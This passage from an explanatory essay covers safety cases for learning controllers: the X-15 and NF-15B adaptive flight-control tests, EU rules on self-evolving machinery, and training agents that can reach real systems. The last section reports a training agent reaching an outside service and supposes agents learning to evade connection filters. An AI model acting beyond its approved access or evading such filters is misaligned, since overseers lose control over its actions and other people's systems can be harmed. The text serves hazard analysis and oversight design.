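V can now grow whenever b·e·d exceeds a·e². Such a difference arises when an actuator reaches its limit, responds late or bends the structure it is attached to.

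In the numerical example, suppose the deflection u can only lie between −1 and 1. If a gust pushes x above 1, then x′ = x + u is positive whatever the controller does, and x keeps growing. The update rule makes k more and more negative, but this can't help because the surface is already at its limit. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2012) proposes a controller for the X-15 that accounts for limits on how far an actuator can move. The X-15's surfaces also had a limit on how fast they could move, which a proof would have to cover.

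Noise causes a slower failure. When the command is zero and m has settled at zero, the measured error equals the measured x, so k′ is −γ times the square of that value and k can only fall. If γ is 10 and the measured signal has a mean square of 0.01, k falls by 0.1 every second and goes from −3 to −15 in two minutes of quiet flight. If the surface responds a tenth of a second late, a gain beyond about −15 makes the aircraft oscillate, although the falling gain does no harm in the ideal equations.

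Engineers can stop the drift by switching off learning when the error is small (a dead zone), adding a damping term that pulls the gains back towards zero, or setting fixed limits on the gains. NASA's F-15 used all three. Each measure changes the rule, so the original proof no longer applies as it stands.

### A pre-trained network with the wrong engine nozzles

The F-15 project began with a network that developers trained on the ground and did not change in flight. It supplied the controller with aerodynamic data, such as how strongly the aircraft pitches when its angle to the airflow changes. Williams reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the developers had used data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. They noticed the mistake only after the 1999 flights, in which the wrong values made the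 aircraft handle worse in pitch. The fault was in the training data, so even a network that reproduced the data perfectly would have given the controller wrong values.

When the project resumed in 2001, the team kept the faulty network to test whether learning in flight could correct it. In the summer of 2003, a program estimated the true values from the aircraft's movements, and a second network learned the corrections using only estimates that had passed several reliability tests. The team recorded the corrections without passing them to the controller, much as the Dutch hospital ran its sepsis model in shadow mode.

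During two automated 15-second manoeuvres, the program estimated almost the same correction for the pitching effect of the airflow angle, 0.0025 and 0.0024, which was more than half the original value. Its corrections for the vertical force were much less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. When the team put the corrections from flight into a simulator, the simulated aircraft behaved more like the real one, and its predicted handling improved by a whole level on the standard scale.

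The in-flight estimates had therefore revealed a real mistake in the training data. Retraining the first network on data for round nozzles would also have fixed it, and engineers could have tested the result on the ground. Learning in flight is easier to justify as a way to handle damage, because nobody can collect data beforehand on every way an aircraft might break.

### Two pilots and a jammed tail

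In 2006, the F-15's networks changed the control gains during flight (Bomben, Smolka et al.). Pitch, roll and yaw each had a separate network, which was little more than a weighted sum of its inputs. The networks' update rule had the same form as the one in the proof, with a damping term added, and ran 80 times a second.

For one test, software locked the left half of the horizontal tail to simulate a jam. Two pilots then flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give these ratings for precise tracking:

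| Position of the locked surface | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A's rating of the first jam improved from 5 to 3 between two flights without help from the network, because he had learned to compensate by moving the stick diagonally. This left little for the network to improve and makes the comparison hard to interpret, since the pilot was adapting as well.

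With the networks learning, pilot A noticed a quicker response in pitch, and in one test the unwanted roll from pitch commands fell by about 30%. But pilot B had a rolling oscillation in two of his three tests. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced it to one weight that fed roll movements into the pitch control. Another weight could have cancelled the effect, but it hardly changed during the task because the errors in roll all fell within the dead zone. The team had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors seen in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres, so even an oscillation rated 7 was too small to trigger learning. A smaller dead zone would probably have corrected the oscillation, but it would also have made the system more sensitive to small errors.

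The three jams should have had nearly the same effect on the aircraft once it had settled. But the software finished the six tests with different weights, because it learned partly from the pilots' stick movements. A good result with pilot A therefore did not test the controller that pilot B used.

### Better margins, rising gain

A second test made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing how its canards, the small wings near the nose, responded to the airflow. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured the phase margin, which is how many more degrees of a cycle the controller's response could lag before an oscillation would sustain itself.

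| Canard setting (more negative is less stable) | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

This is good evidence that adaptation can rescue an aircraft from a change its designers did not allow for. But a phase margin describes a controller with fixed weights, and these weights kept changing, especially after the larger simulated failures, so Bosworth had to use their average over each measurement. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at −1.50, the gain of the control loop rose again and one weight reached its limit. Bosworth warns that if the gain kept rising, the aircraft's structure could eventually vibrate.

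The learning rule reduced tracking error but contained no measure of stability, so nothing in it limited the gain to a safe value. The X-15's rule was quite different, but in both aircraft the automatic adjustment could raise the gain too far.

### A safety case for an update rule

The safety case for a learning controller has to cover every set of parameters that the controller might reach, whereas the case for a frozen model covers only one function. Engineers can divide the case for a learning controller into two claims: the update rule never takes the parameters outside certain limits, and the aircraft is safe with any parameters inside those limits.

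Hard limits in the software make the first part easy to prove, but the second is difficult. The F-15's pitch network had seven weights, so trying ten values for each gives ten million combinations, which a fast simulation might be able to check. One of the ACAS Xu networks has 13,000 parameters, far too many to check this way. Even a complete check would not rule out instability, because a controller that is stable at every fixed setting can still become unstable while it moves quickly between settings. Engineers therefore also have to limit the speed of learning or test the learning rule as it runs, with realistic pilots, failures, noise and actuators.

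Narrow limits make the proof easier but leave less room to adapt. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suspect that the limit on one pitch weight prevented the F-15 from tracking commands more closely after the simulated jam.

Engineers can also add a monitor that switches to a fallback. In the first F-15 system, the monitor compared the aerodynamic values with a table of permitted ranges and disengaged the experimental system after one large error or a series of persistent ones. In the later flights, the learning software ran on a research computer that had no backup. The limits and monitors ran on the flight-critical computers, so the safety argument could rest mostly on conventional software.

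A fallback has to work in the state in which it takes over. This is simple for a test aircraft with a simulated failure, because the software can remove the failure and return to the ordinary controller. If the tail is really jammed, the ordinary controller may be unable to fly the aircraft. The monitor also has to act in time. In the X-15's last dive, the aircraft broke up only 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

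### "Self-evolving" components in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains special rules for machines that learn. Manufacturers have to comply with it from 20 January 2027, according to the safety equipment maker Pilz (2023). The European Parliament lists six higher-risk categories of product that a third party must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and another is machinery with such systems built in. For these categories, the draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm that the manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an organisation authorised to carry out such assessments.

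If the network that guards the robot arm kept learning in the factory, it would clearly belong on this list, but it is less clear whether a frozen network does. Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and certification, argues that it does, because its behaviour evolved during training and appears during operation. On that reading, most machine-learning components with a safety function would need a third-party assessment.

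The wording fits learning after the sale better than it fits a frozen network. In the passage quoted by IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. A frozen network does not evolve after the sale. But two of the regulation's reasons for putting a category on the strict list, a lack of suitable standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk, apply to frozen neural networks, at least until ISO/IEC finishes the successor to TR 5469.

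The European Commission's guide to the regulation, which IBF Solutions expects in the fourth quarter of 2026, may settle the matter. In the meantime, the notified bodies have a recommendation sheet on the two categories, number 00.513 in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). It makes sense to ask a notified body early, because a manufacturer who wrongly treats a frozen network as self-evolving pays for an unnecessary assessment, and one who makes the opposite mistake may have to take the product off the market.

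Learning after the sale does not automatically require a new assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if, among other things, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. This rule resembles the FDA's change plans, but it does not require anyone to test a new version before use. A provider can rarely predict exactly what a system will learn, so in practice the advance description will have to consist largely of limits, as on the F-15.

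The AI Act also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs become input for later operation, the kind of feedback loop that affected the retrained hospital models. The Act's definition of an AI system includes models that never change after deployment, so freezing a model will not exempt its provider from the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet.

### Training runs that can reach real systems

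Reinforcement learning in a simulator can produce a dangerous controller, but the controller can't hurt anyone until it is installed. An agent that can act on real systems during training can cause harm before it is deployed. Developers now train language-model agents to use tools such as web browsers and command lines, and these tools may connect to computers that other people depend on. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training run had reached an outside service.

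Tests before release come too late to prevent such harm. It helps to test the model during training, but a later version may have skills that those tests did not measure.

During training, the agent will also try actions that no developer anticipated. If it takes a harmful action once in a million steps, a run of 50 million steps will contain about 50 such actions. If a harmful action raises the reward, training makes it more frequent, as with the brake that did not respond to pedestrians.

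A training run with access to real systems therefore needs its own hazard analysis. The hazard might be that the agent can change something outside the approved environment. The control structure would include the developers who grant permissions, the software that restricts the agent's connections, the monitoring system and the staff who can stop the run. STPA's four questions apply directly. For example, the command to stop may come too late. An agent that takes ten actions a second will take 36,000 more if nobody reads an alert for an hour.

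The strongest claims in such an analysis hold for any parameters that training could produce. One example is the claim that the training computers have no physical or wireless connection to outside systems. A filter that blocks certain connections is weaker evidence, because the agent may become better at evading it as training continues. Results from testing the filter against an early version of the agent may then not hold for a later one, so developers have to repeat the tests during training.

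Stopping is easier than in an aircraft, because a training run can halt partway through without causing a crash. But staff have to stop the agent's actions as well as the updates to its parameters, because an agent with frozen parameters can still use its tools. They also can't take back a message that has already reached another computer.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before training of the most capable models continues. A safety case for a training run should state in advance which observations will end the run. Otherwise, staff have to interpret each warning while under pressure to finish, much as ground control continued the X-15's mission after Adams reported his warning lights.
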